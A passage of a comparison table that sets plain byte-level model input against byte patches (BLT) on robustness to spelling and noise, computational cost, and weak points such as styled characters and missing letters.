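| Plain byte-level input | About a quarter less loss from spelling, grammar and noise | About 5.5 times the computation for 2,000 tokens | Styled characters, scientific notation |
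| Bytes grouped into patches (BLT) | Robustness score of 72 instead of 59 with the same training text | Training a new model, with up to about 50% more computation if patches are as short as tokens | Missing letters, which cost it almost as much as a subword model |
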